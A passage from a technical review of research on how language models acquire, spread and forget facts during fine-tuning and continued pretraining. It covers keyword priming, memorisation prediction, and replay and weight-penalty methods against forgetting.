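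All these experiments use training data packed with short facts, unlike most developers' data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses that contain facts only incidentally. After five passes, accuracy on facts the model had known well was only 2.6 points lower than at the start, or about six more wrong answers on a test of 229 questions, though it was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of the runs. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above where it started, and response quality was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

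## Can the effects of a new fact be predicted before training?

If developers could predict which facts a model will learn easily and which will affect unrelated answers, they could rewrite or drop the troublesome ones before training. Kaplan and colleagues found one warning sign, the overlap between new names and old ones, but measuring it inside the model requires access to activations. Output probabilities are easier to obtain, and they show how surprising a new text is to the model before training. This surprise predicts quite a lot about the effects of training on the text.

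### One text, many answers

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) introduces Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text leads up to one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven styles, ranging from plain true facts through exaggeration and fantasy to words in random order. Each keyword therefore appears in both natural and absurd contexts.

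Each text had its own training run. It took one of the eight places in every batch for 20 to 40 updates in a row, while instruction data or Wikipedia text filled the others. Sun and colleagues then compared the keyword's probability before and after training, both in its own text and after unrelated openings on the same theme:

memorisation score = probability after training / probability before, given the text's own opening

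priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before) over the unrelated openings

Priming is a term from psychology, where it means that exposure to one thing influences the response to a later, related one. Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that a text about "vermilion" has these effects:

| Opening | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of sand is | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |
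| The colour of polluted water is | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 50 |
| The colour of human skin is | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 |

The priming score is (200 + 50 + 20) / 3 = 90. If the keyword's probability in its own text rises from 0.0004 to 0.8, the memorisation score is 2,000. Even with a priming score of 90, "vermilion" would appear only once or twice in a hundred sampled answers. The average also depends heavily on the openings where the keyword was least likely before training. If its probability after the sand opening had been 0.00001 before training, the priming score would be 690, even though the trained model would behave the same.

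In the real experiment, one text started with hurricanes and ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, PaLM 2 completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also applied the word to sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker when the sentences it had to complete were about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

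Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the length of the text, its readability and the model's loss on it. The probability the model gave the keyword in its text predicted priming most reliably. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 and very little when it was higher. The researchers chose this threshold by inspecting the plots, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

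The relationship also appeared within each group of 110 texts that share a keyword, which makes the result more convincing. A correlation across different keywords could arise just because a word that is rare in sentences about colour has more room for its ratio to grow. But all 110 texts about vermilion, for example, start from the same model and use the same test openings, so the "before" probabilities in their priming scores are identical.

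The relationship also appeared in Gemma 2B, Llama 7B, two sizes of PaLM 2 and an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2. Three exposures to the text, one every twenty updates, were enough to produce it. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship was much weaker.

### Reducing the spread

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies, which reduced priming by between about 50 and 96 per cent, depending on the remedy and the model. In "stepping-stone" rewriting, another language model rewrites the text so that a related description comes before the keyword, which makes the keyword less surprising. One original text gives the main colour of a ripe banana as vermilion. In the rewritten version, the banana is a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". When applied to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, this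 method reduced priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The models still memorised the original texts.

They regard the stepping-stone rewrites as a strong test of whether low keyword probability causes priming. Picking the worst texts exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second measurement. That can't explain the whole reduction, however, because ordinary rewording and adding the consequences of the claim both reduced priming less than stepping stones did. A more serious problem is that the rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability, since it also teaches the model that vermilion is a red-orange, which is true. If the stepping stone is now the surprising word, the model might describe sand as red-orange, and the priming score would miss this because it tracks only the keyword.

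The other remedy changes the weight update rather than the text. After training, Sun and colleagues cancelled the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes. Median priming fell by 96 per cent in PaLM 2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama. Memorisation was largely intact, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Cancelling only 4 per cent had little effect. The researchers found the method by accident while testing which changes could be discarded, and they don't know why it works.

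### False facts that last

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) used an earlier dataset, also called Outlandish, which had only five facts, but they tracked those facts for much longer. They wrote paragraphs that contradict common knowledge, such as one claiming that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each paragraph had a mundane counterpart that used the same keywords sensibly, and a version with its words in random order. The team inserted the paragraphs into the fine-tuning data of PaLM 8B, usually in up to 200 phrasings, then stopped inserting them and checked whether the model still predicted the keywords.

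The model retained the contradictory facts longest. Forgetting was fast at first, then levelled off, and the model still predicted some of the keywords 10,000 updates later, even after only ten exposures. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner. The contradictory facts also spread most into other contexts. After training on the paragraph about mammals, the model used "79" for their running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content.

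Simple false statements from CounterFact, an existing dataset, also lasted for thousands of updates after 100 insertions, so a fact doesn't have to be bizarre to persist. But in most of these runs, each insertion made up half of a batch of two. A false sentence in a normal training run would make up a far smaller share of its batch.

The results for the jumbled paragraphs don't fit well with the later finding about keyword probability. Their keywords must also have been hard to predict, yet the paragraphs caused less priming than the contradictory facts. A surprising keyword may not be enough to cause strong priming, and the model may also need a coherent sentence to learn an association from. This is at most a suggestion, because it is based on only five facts.

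The 2024 remedy looks like the opposite of the later one. Every 500 updates, Sun and colleagues kept the largest 15 per cent of the accumulated weight changes and cancelled the rest. This erased the false fact almost completely while largely sparing the fine-tuning task. The difference probably lies in what produced the largest changes. Over 500 updates, ordinary fine-tuning examples far outnumber insertions of the false fact and presumably account for most of the large changes, so cancelling the smaller ones removes the fact. In the later experiment, every batch included the new text, so its effects could be among the largest.

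### Facts that the model half knows

A developer would want to forecast how quickly a model will learn a new fact, as well as the side effects of learning it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* measures this speed with pairs of medical terms and their code numbers. For example, ataxia is HP:0001251 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of symptoms and other abnormalities. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked Llama 3.1 8B for each code 50 times and classed a fact as latent if at least one sample was correct. They then used LoRA to train the model on 800 pairs, each phrased five ways, for 20 passes.

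The model knew 2.8 per cent of the codes before training. By the end, it had produced 71.9 per cent correctly after at least one pass, including any it later forgot. Latent facts took 2.9 passes to learn on average, and the others 11.4.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi analysed these times with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and treated the first correct answer as the event. The hazard is the rate at which the model learns facts it has not yet learned, and the hazard ratio compares this rate for two kinds of fact. For latent facts the ratio was about 2.6 (2.72 in the paper's table of results). If the model learns 5 per cent of the remaining non-latent facts in some pass, it would be expected to learn about 13 per cent of the remaining latent facts that are otherwise similar. The total numbers learned differed by a smaller factor. By the twentieth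 pass the model had learned 98.4 per cent of the latent facts and 69.7 per cent of the others. The hazard ratio changed during training, so 2.6 is an average.

Latency had the highest ratio of the four predictors, but it is not directly comparable with the second-highest, which was for the number of disease annotations for a term. That ratio was 2.42 for each standard deviation, so a term two standard deviations above another would have a ratio of 2.42², or about 5.9, more than double the ratio for latency.

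The experimenters also trained the model on 400 pairs from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins, and withheld another 400. The model got 379 of the withheld codes wrong at first, and it produced only 22 of these (5.8 per cent) correctly at any point. This is unsurprising, because one term's code gives almost no information about another's. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) suggests that models might infer withheld identifiers more often if they resembled words, as gene symbols do.

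Nearly all of the 22 codes were latent, with a hazard ratio of 13.67 and a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.39 to 42.59. Fine-tuning seems to have led the model to give answers it was already close to giving. Some may have been correct by chance, because each code had twenty opportunities to be correct and any small change to the weights can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. The model also got 24 of the 43 codes it had known at the start wrong at least once, and codes outside the training set were much more likely to be lost. Latency did not predict which codes it would lose, but the test was weak, since a model that gives a code under greedy decoding will usually also produce it at least once in 50 samples.

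### Predicting which texts a model will recite

Whether a model will recite a passage may be the easiest outcome to predict. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for a single pass on a million passages from each of six sources, including emails, books, computer code and chat logs. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They left out passages the model could complete before fine-tuning.

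A classifier used six measurements of each passage to predict memorisation. One is how far a standard compression program can shrink the passage. Two come from the model's outputs: its perplexity on the passage and how unevenly the loss is spread over the tokens. The other three are the size of the gradient, and the absolute and relative fall in the loss after one trial update, which is then discarded. The classifier learned how these measurements relate to memorisation from one completed fine-tuning run, and could then score new passages before the next run.

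The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen memorised passage a higher score than a randomly chosen unmemorised one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia 1.4B:

| Predictors | Lowest AUC of the six sources | Highest AUC of the six sources |
|---|---|---|
| Compression only | 0.603 | 0.777 |
| Output probabilities only | 0.865 | 0.995 |
| Gradient and trial update only | 0.822 | 0.999 |
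| All six | 0.900 | 0.999 |

Output probabilities alone predict memorisation nearly as well as the full set of measures, and using them doesn't require access to the weights. On average, the model assigned memorised passages higher probability beforehand, and they were easier to compress and quicker to learn in the trial update.

A predictor with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when memorisation is rare. In general web text, Pythia memorised about 150 passages in a million. If the 10,000 passages with the highest scores include 95 per cent of the memorised ones, only about 142 of those 10,000 were memorised. A developer would still have far fewer passages to check than the full million. In chat logs, where memorisation was more common but harder to predict, the highest-scoring 1 per cent contained only 7 per cent of the memorised passages.

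The forecasts also carried over between models. A classifier trained on one model family and applied to another had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.964 within the same family. Borkar and colleagues also removed the riskiest 10 per cent of passages before fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Memorisation of computer code fell from 3.72 to 1.87 per cent of passages, and memorisation of web text and books disappeared. Removing a random 10 per cent made little difference.

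This forecast is about wording. Borkar and colleagues did not test whether the models could use what they had memorised, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models often could not.

### Do the forecasts agree?

The effects of surprising texts spread most and, in the 2024 experiment, lasted longest. But models learn material fastest when they already partly know it, as Ou and colleagues found, and they are more likely to memorise unsurprising passages.

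Most of the apparent conflict disappears when learning is separated from its side effects. Keyword probability and latency both reflect how probable the right continuation is before training. If a code has a probability of 0.02, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 samples is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. At 0.001 it is about 5 per cent. Latent facts are therefore mostly those with a probability of around one per cent or more, well above the level at which priming began. The probability of a less likely fact has to rise further, so the fact takes longer to learn and may cause more side effects.

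The scores also measure different things. A keyword whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.9 has a memorisation score of 90,000, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 has a score of 9, even though the model is now equally likely to produce either. Borkar and colleagues measure only whether the model can recite the passage after training.

It is harder to reconcile how long the contradictory facts lasted with the other findings. The amount of training may partly explain this. Most of those facts appeared many times, enough for the model to learn them despite their improbability, whereas Borkar and colleagues trained on each passage once, apart from duplicates. Surprising facts could be hard to learn but still last once learned. Testing this would require bringing surprising and unsurprising facts to the same level of recall, then comparing how they fade and how far they spread, which none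 of these studies did.

The facts that developers most need to teach a model are the ones it gives the lowest probability. These are probably also the slowest to learn and the most likely to appear in contexts where they don't belong.

### Why a good predictor is not yet an explanation

Sun and colleagues considered the obvious explanation for priming, that a surprising text requires a larger change, and the arithmetic of the loss makes this plausible. The upward push on the keyword's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the keyword's current probability. This quantity is 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.999 at 0.001, so the first push is nearly the same in both cases. But the pushes continue until p is close to 1, so a less probable keyword needs a larger total change. Measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), going from 0.1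 to 0.9 is a change of 4.4, while going from 0.00001 to 0.9 is a change of 13.7.

Over the first five training updates, priming grew in step with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 also differed significantly from the original, despite having the same architecture. All four models show the same link between keyword probability and priming, but it seems to arise in different ways. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

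Borkar and colleagues compared memorised and unmemorised passages that had nearly the same starting loss and the same fall in loss after the trial update. The memorised ones usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group, for Pythia and mathematical web pages, memorised passages had a median of about 4,700 matches and the others had 35. The loss and the trial update indicate how easily a model learns a passage, but whether the model recites it seems to depend partly on repetition elsewhere in the data.

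A method that explains why a model forgets can predict forgetting less accurately than one that doesn't. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected one wrong answer at a time and predicted which previously correct answers would change. For example, correcting a question about public relations made a model misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. One of their methods assumes that changes in the raw scores of words carry over from the corrected example to the old one, which would explain the error. With full fine-tuning, this method did slightly better on BART0, a small older model, than a baseline that relied only on which answers had changed often before, but it did worse than the baseline on FLAN-T5. A classifier that gives no reasons outperformed both on both models.

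A later study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), recorded how much models forgot of many old texts after learning each of many tasks. It used these records to predict the effects of a new task, much as a shop recommends products based on other customers' purchases. In one test, the predictions had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 58, compared with 6.4 for guessing. The method normally needs measurements on about 30 old examples after training on the new task, so it does not quite predict forgetting in advance. Text similarity and gradient similarity each had a correlation with forgetting of less than 0.1. Similarity seems to be a poor guide to forgetting across very different tasks, although it mattered a great deal in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where all the facts answered the same question.

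Some predictions are more accurate when they use the model's internal representations. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned an arbitrary new label to each answer to a known kind of question. For example, if "crab" replaces "Europe" when the question is which continent a city is in, a model that learns to answer "crab" for Paris should also do so for Munich, provided it can use what it already knows about continents. Across 70 kinds of fact and eleven models, the accuracy of a linear probe before fine-tuning correlated with success on untrained cases at 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's accuracy in answering the original question.

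The comparison favours the probe, however, because the probe's task is close to the fine-tuning task. The probe learns to sort places by continent from the model's activations, and the fine-tuned model has to learn the same sorting under different names, from the same places. The behavioural measure uses only one question per place. A fairer behavioural measure would put some of the relabelled examples in the prompt and test whether the model extends the pattern to new places without training.

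## How much does a model forget when training moves on?

Developers who train a model on recent text want it to keep the facts that are still true, replace the ones that have changed and add new ones. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested each of these separately on Google's T5, a model with 737 million weights whose web text dates from April 2019. For example, the model should keep Barack Obama's birthplace, update Cristiano Ronaldo's club and learn who won the 2020 US election. After training for four passes on about 220,000 news articles, the model completed 12.9 per cent of lasting facts correctly, down from 24.2 per cent. Its score on changed facts rose from 1.6 to 10.2 per cent, and its final score on new facts was 3.8 per cent.

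To compare training methods, they divide the loss by the gains:

FUAR = points lost on lasting facts / (points gained on changed facts + points gained on new facts)

The ratio was 1.08 for plain training. It compares percentages rather than numbers of facts, and the tests differ in size and difficulty, so Jang and colleagues take it too literally when they interpret it as roughly one old fact forgotten for each fact learned. The ratio is still useful for ranking methods on the same tests.

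Repeating articles lowered the model's score on lasting facts. After eight passes over a tenth of the articles, the model scored 11.9 per cent, even though it had made only a fifth as many updates. Splitting those articles by date and training on the two halves in turn lowered the score further, to 9.4 per cent, perhaps because the learning rate rose again at the start of the second half.

### Twenty facts in a row

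O'Neill and colleagues study what happens to individual facts when a model is then taught more. In their main experiment, they taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts one after another, making 24 updates for each. In one version, all 24 updates used the same sentence in two fixed formats. In the other, each update used a different example, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in a particular situation, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts.

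They wrote five kinds of test question. For Zorvathine, their name for the metal that melts when it gets colder, a recall question asks how the metal behaves, and a paraphrase question asks the same thing in other words. An application question asks how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. A composition question, like the one about liquid nitrogen, also requires other knowledge. A counterfactual question asks how the metal differs from ordinary ones.

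Right after the model learned a fact by repetition, its lenient score, which gives credit for just stating the fact, was 26 to 28 percentage points above its strict score. Varied examples reduced the difference to 3 or 4 points. Some of these examples spelled out the fact's consequences, but in a longer run of 192 updates, examples that only restated the fact or asked for it also reduced the difference, from 27 points to 5.

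After training on the twentieth fact, the model was tested again on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, and excluding counterfactual questions, it answered 1 per cent correctly when every fact had been taught with repeated statements and 46 per cent when every fact had been taught with varied examples. A second set of facts gave 2.9 and 36.8 per cent, so the contrast does not depend on one particular choice of facts.

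Some of the shortfall from 100 per cent has nothing to do with memory. After being taught twenty facts with varied examples, the model scored 62 per cent on a small set of unrelated problems in mathematics, general knowledge and formatting, down from 81 per cent. When O'Neill and colleagues put the taught facts back into the prompt, the model answered only 77 per cent of the application and composition questions correctly, so it would have missed many of them even if it had remembered every fact.

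### The effect of what comes next

Every fact in a run had the same kind of training, so the 1 and 46 per cent do not show whether varied examples make a fact more durable or make it less damaging to the facts before it. O'Neill and colleagues separated these possibilities with a second experiment. They taught the model one fact by either method, then ten more by the same method or the other one, and tested it on the first. They did this for 24 first facts, with three runs of each.

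| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts taught with repeated statements | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

A model seems to forget earlier facts less when later training uses varied examples. Changing the later training from repeated to varied examples raised the score by an average of 37.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing the training for the first fact changed the score by −2.4 points (interval −9.2 to 4.1), so it may have had no effect.

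The bottom right cell is surprising, though, because facts taught with varied examples start out easier to use than facts learned by rote, and one would expect them to stay that way. Perhaps later training on varied examples also teaches the model to use the facts it learned by rote, much as training on celebrities helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model retrieve facts about other people.

Repeated statements may do more harm because they change the model more. Updates on one sentence presumably push the weights in much the same direction each time, while updates on different examples partly cancel out. O'Neill and colleagues confirm that the repeated statements produced larger net changes, but they did not control for this. Until somebody compares the two kinds of training when both change the weights by the same amount, the result is good evidence that their effects differ but weaker evidence that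 variety is the reason.

The wrong answers suggest a more specific kind of harm, in which the model learns to reply with what it was taught most recently, whatever the question. In the three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 of 57 cases. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained something from a fact taught later. Yet the sentence stating the forgotten fact had kept a median of 69 per cent of its original gain in log-probability. Whether a model can still be made to use what remains is a separate question, which other researchers have studied by trying to reverse forgetting.

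### Other ways to write the same facts

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one model learns to match the next-token probabilities of another. The teacher was a frozen copy of the current model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student had to give similar answers without it. When the student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, the final score on earlier facts was 13 per cent. When the student wrote the answers during training and the teacher supplied the probabilities, the score was 27 or 31 per cent, depending on the measure of difference between the two models. Having the student write the answers seems to help, but direct training on the varied examples scored higher, at 46 per cent.

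Models with a larger gap between lenient and strict scores after training on one fact tended to retain less after training on twenty (rank correlation of −0.68 across fifteen combinations of data, method and type of update). This partly restates the main result, because training on repeated statements tends to produce both a larger gap and worse retention.

Another idea is to stop successive updates from interfering with each other. A method called O-LoRA adds a penalty that pushes each new pair of LoRA matrices to respond to different directions in the model's activations than the earlier pairs do. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it made a negligible difference to accuracy on application and composition questions, which was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it. Because the updates hardly overlapped even without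 the penalty, the test provides little evidence about updates that overlap heavily.

### Does paraphrasing protect the fact itself?

Chang and colleagues found that a model forgot a passage slightly more slowly after training on paraphrases of it than after training on exact repeats. This seems to conflict with the result in the table, where the wording of the first fact hardly mattered.

The two studies had different set-ups. Chang and colleagues spread out the exposures, returned to ordinary pretraining text in large batches, and measured log-probability. O'Neill and colleagues made their updates in a row, went on to more invented facts one example at a time, and counted correct answers.

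Ordinary pretraining text is very varied, so the fairest comparison is with the right-hand column of the table, where the later facts came with varied examples. The score for the first fact there did not differ clearly between repetition (47.8 per cent) and varied training (44.2 per cent). Repeated and paraphrased passages also ended about level in the pretraining experiment, and paraphrases did not always slow forgetting. At the latest 7B checkpoint, the decay constant for prompts that combine several sentences was higher after paraphrases (0.19) than after repeats (0.16). The results of the two experiments therefore agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them, and neither experiment gives much reason to think that rewording a fact makes it last.

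### Training on later web pages

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an update much closer to what a developer would do than teaching a model twenty false facts about metals. The researchers continued pretraining six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, all collected after each model's training cut-off. They then asked the models questions drawn from daily news, some about events before the cut-off and some about events after it.

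An average score can stay level while many answers change, so they also compared the answers to each question before and after training. Questions that the model got right both times, or wrong both times, do not affect the difference, which leaves

change in accuracy = share that went from wrong to right − share that went from right to wrong

They call the first share acquisition and the second forgetting. For the true-or-false questions, in percentages of all the questions in each group:

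| Model | Before cut-off: wrong to right | Before cut-off: right to wrong | Net | After cut-off: wrong to right | After cut-off: right to wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 25.3 | 13.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 20.6 | 15.6 | +5.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 | 21.5 | 16.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 | 18.1 | 13.2 | +4.9 |
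| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 16.0 | 14.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | −1.1 |

On multiple-choice questions, fewer answers changed, and all six models had a net gain of 1.2 to 6.4 points on events after the cut-off. Across both formats, five of the six models also improved on events before the cut-off. Every model's average over thirteen general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of its original level, although the OLMo 2 models lost up to 6 points on a test of common sense. The models therefore showed no catastrophic forgetting by the usual standards.

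The table shows a good deal of forgetting underneath the averages. Öncel and colleagues pooled 191 pairs of rates from different models, learning rates and other settings and fitted a line to them:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

If a model corrects 20 per cent of the answers, the line predicts it will spoil 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.025 = 14.5 per cent. If it corrects less than about 6 per cent, the predicted loss is larger than the gain. Acquisition and loss both rose with the learning rate, and the gap between them was widest at intermediate learning rates of around 0.00001 to 0.00005.

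But many of these changes may have little to do with facts. Suppose a model guesses on every true-or-false question, and its guesses after training are unrelated to its guesses before. About a quarter of its answers will go from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong, so it will seem to have learned and forgotten many facts even though it never knew any of the answers. Random changes in guesses raise the measured rates of learning and forgetting together, which would also produce some of the correlation behind the line. Researchers could better estimate how many facts the model gained or lost by asking each question in several wordings and counting only answers that are consistently right or wrong.

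The gains may also reflect more than new knowledge. In the true-or-false test, OLMo 2 7B improved more on old events than on new ones, which is hard to explain by new knowledge alone. Öncel and colleagues also tested the models on news published after the last of their training pages, and five of the six improved. The average gain across all six was 0.028 on a score that gives rare and common answers equal weight, compared with 0.043 on the main set of questions about events after the cut-off. The researchers present this as evidence that the models did not memorise related articles. It also suggests that much of the improvement came from better background knowledge or a better way of answering, since no training page could have reported those events.

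The scores for older events probably held up because many pages in the new training data had been crawled before. In the web crawls that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl, and the models may have already trained on many of the other pages. The researchers regard this as a form of accidental replay, and they point out that developers who update a model from fresh crawls will get it too. A team that trains only on its own new documents will not get this repeated exposure to older pages.

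### Replaying old text

An early test of deliberate replay went badly. When Jang and colleagues mixed old pretraining text into the news articles, the ratio of losses to gains rose to 1.74, the worst of all their methods. The old text protected a few lasting facts, with a final score of 13.9 per cent instead of 12.9, but the model learned far fewer changed facts. Their method also phased out the old text during training, so it gave the least protection at the end, which may partly explain why later results are so much better.

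In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) added a replay loss on old text to the usual loss on new text. For the replay loss, they tried the ordinary next-token loss and the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model, a restraint like the one in self-distillation. If the frozen copy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3 at some point in a text, the KL divergence trains the model to keep both probabilities. The next-token loss uses only the word that appears in the text, so it gives a much noisier signal.

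Replay can use generated text in place of the real old text, because a language model can generate text resembling what it trained on. If the frozen copy generates the text, the two versions of the loss push the weights in the same direction on average. In one test, a model with 205 million weights was pretrained on educational web pages and then trained on mathematics. Replay with the KL divergence led to the least forgetting, whether the text was real or generated, and replay with the next-token loss led to only slightly more. The model learned less and forgot more with LoRA and no replay than with full fine-tuning.

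The choice of loss matters more when the replayed text doesn't come from the model's own pretraining data. Marek and colleagues taught the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they substituted those of another model, OLMo 3. This worked well with the KL divergence, but with the next-token loss it caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because the model was now learning a second new kind of text. They also had Llama generate replay text from only the marker that starts a document, which produced medical abstracts, fairy tales and computer code. Under the KL divergence, this text worked as well as the substitute data.

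Replay also changes the best learning rate. Without replay, a lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same result. With replay, a model can train at a high learning rate and finish much sooner while forgetting little.

Replay can't add capacity to a model. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then taught it Spanish. However strongly they weighted the replay, the model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. Something similar may explain why Llama 3.2 1B did worst in the test on news, since its pretraining used up to 9 trillion tokens, or around 9,000 per weight. This is only a suggestion, because the test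 covered six models that differ in many other ways. Most of the replay experiments also used very small models and measured forgetting by the loss on old text, which Liao and colleagues found can hide the forgetting of facts.

### Why penalties on weight changes work less well

An older approach to forgetting needs no old text at all during the new training. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, estimates how important each weight is for what the model has already learned and penalises changes to the important ones:

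loss = loss on new text + (k/2) × sum of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why this fails for facts while replay succeeds. They analyse a single-layer model in which each token of a sentence adds some support to each possible answer. Training moves this support towards values that reflect how often the token and the answer occur together. If the old data stop appearing, the support drifts towards values that reflect the frequencies in the new data, regardless of where it started.

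Replay changes those frequencies. If α is the share of new data in the mixture, the target for each token becomes

(1 − α) × frequencies in the old data + α × frequencies in the new data

Suppose people called Mowdy work for one company in the old texts and another in the new ones. With no replay, the model eventually links the name only to the second company. With 10 per cent replay, a tenth of the target stays with the first company however long training lasts, and the other parts of a person's name can help determine which company is correct.

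According to Wang and colleagues, a penalty on weight changes slows the drift but leaves its destination the same. Taken as a general statement, this is too strong. Consider a single weight whose old value is 0 and whose best value for the new text is 1. With a loss of ½(w − 1)² and a penalty of ½cw², training ends at

w = 1 / (1 + c)

which is 0.5 if c is 1. The penalty has clearly moved the end point. If c is 0.01, however, the weight ends at 0.99, as if there were almost no penalty. The theory depends on the second case. Wang and colleagues argue that retaining what a token contributes requires every one of the weights involved to be important, and that this does not happen when a model stores many facts.

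Their experiments support the practical conclusion. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on biographies of 20,000 others. After the first stage, Pythia, with 160 million weights, predicted the first token of about 95 per cent of the original facts in new wordings. After the second stage, it predicted 9.1 per cent without a penalty and 8.7 to 9.1 per cent with one, depending on its strength. The penalty also reduced the share of new facts that the model reproduced exactly, from 69 per cent to between 10 and 40 per cent.

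Replay did far better. When 10 per cent of the training text consisted of old biographies, one for each original person, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights kept 94 per cent accuracy on the old facts, compared with 25 per cent without replay. When the same amount of replay covered only half of the people, with two biographies each, accuracy was 83 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that replay should cover as many facts as possible. But replay also seems to protect many facts that it does not contain. If the model still scored about 94 per cent on the people whose biographies were replayed, it must have scored about 2 × 83 − 94 = 72 per cent on the others.

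Generated text was a poorer substitute here than in the work of Marek and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' method, STOC, picks the parts of each new text that the model attends to most and has the old model continue them. With 10 per cent of such text, Qwen kept 65 per cent accuracy on the old facts, compared with 63 per cent for an earlier method that starts from a special token. Both results are much better than 25 per cent but well short of the 94 per cent with real biographies. A model's own samples may represent its general style and knowledge well but still leave out most of 100,000 specific people, or get their details wrong.

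### What an assistant should replay

Users mostly talk to instruction-tuned models, which have further training in answering requests. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three such models, each with about 3 or 4 billion weights, on 9,600 questions and answers about either recent biomedical articles or engineering documents. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require written answers, and by 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that they scored by comparing the probabilities of the options.

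After fine-tuning, the models' median reply on a test of instruction following shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter. The fine-tuning answers averaged only about 30 tokens, and the models evidently learned their format along with the facts.

The remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then use the KL divergence to hold the fine-tuned model close to the original on those answers. Shi and colleagues also tried replaying other material. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points:

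| What the model replays | Change in instruction following | Average decline on five benchmarks | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new facts' own answers | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Its own free text, with no instruction | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Ready-made answers to general instructions | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Its own answers, with the next-token loss | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
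| Its own answers, with the KL divergence | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

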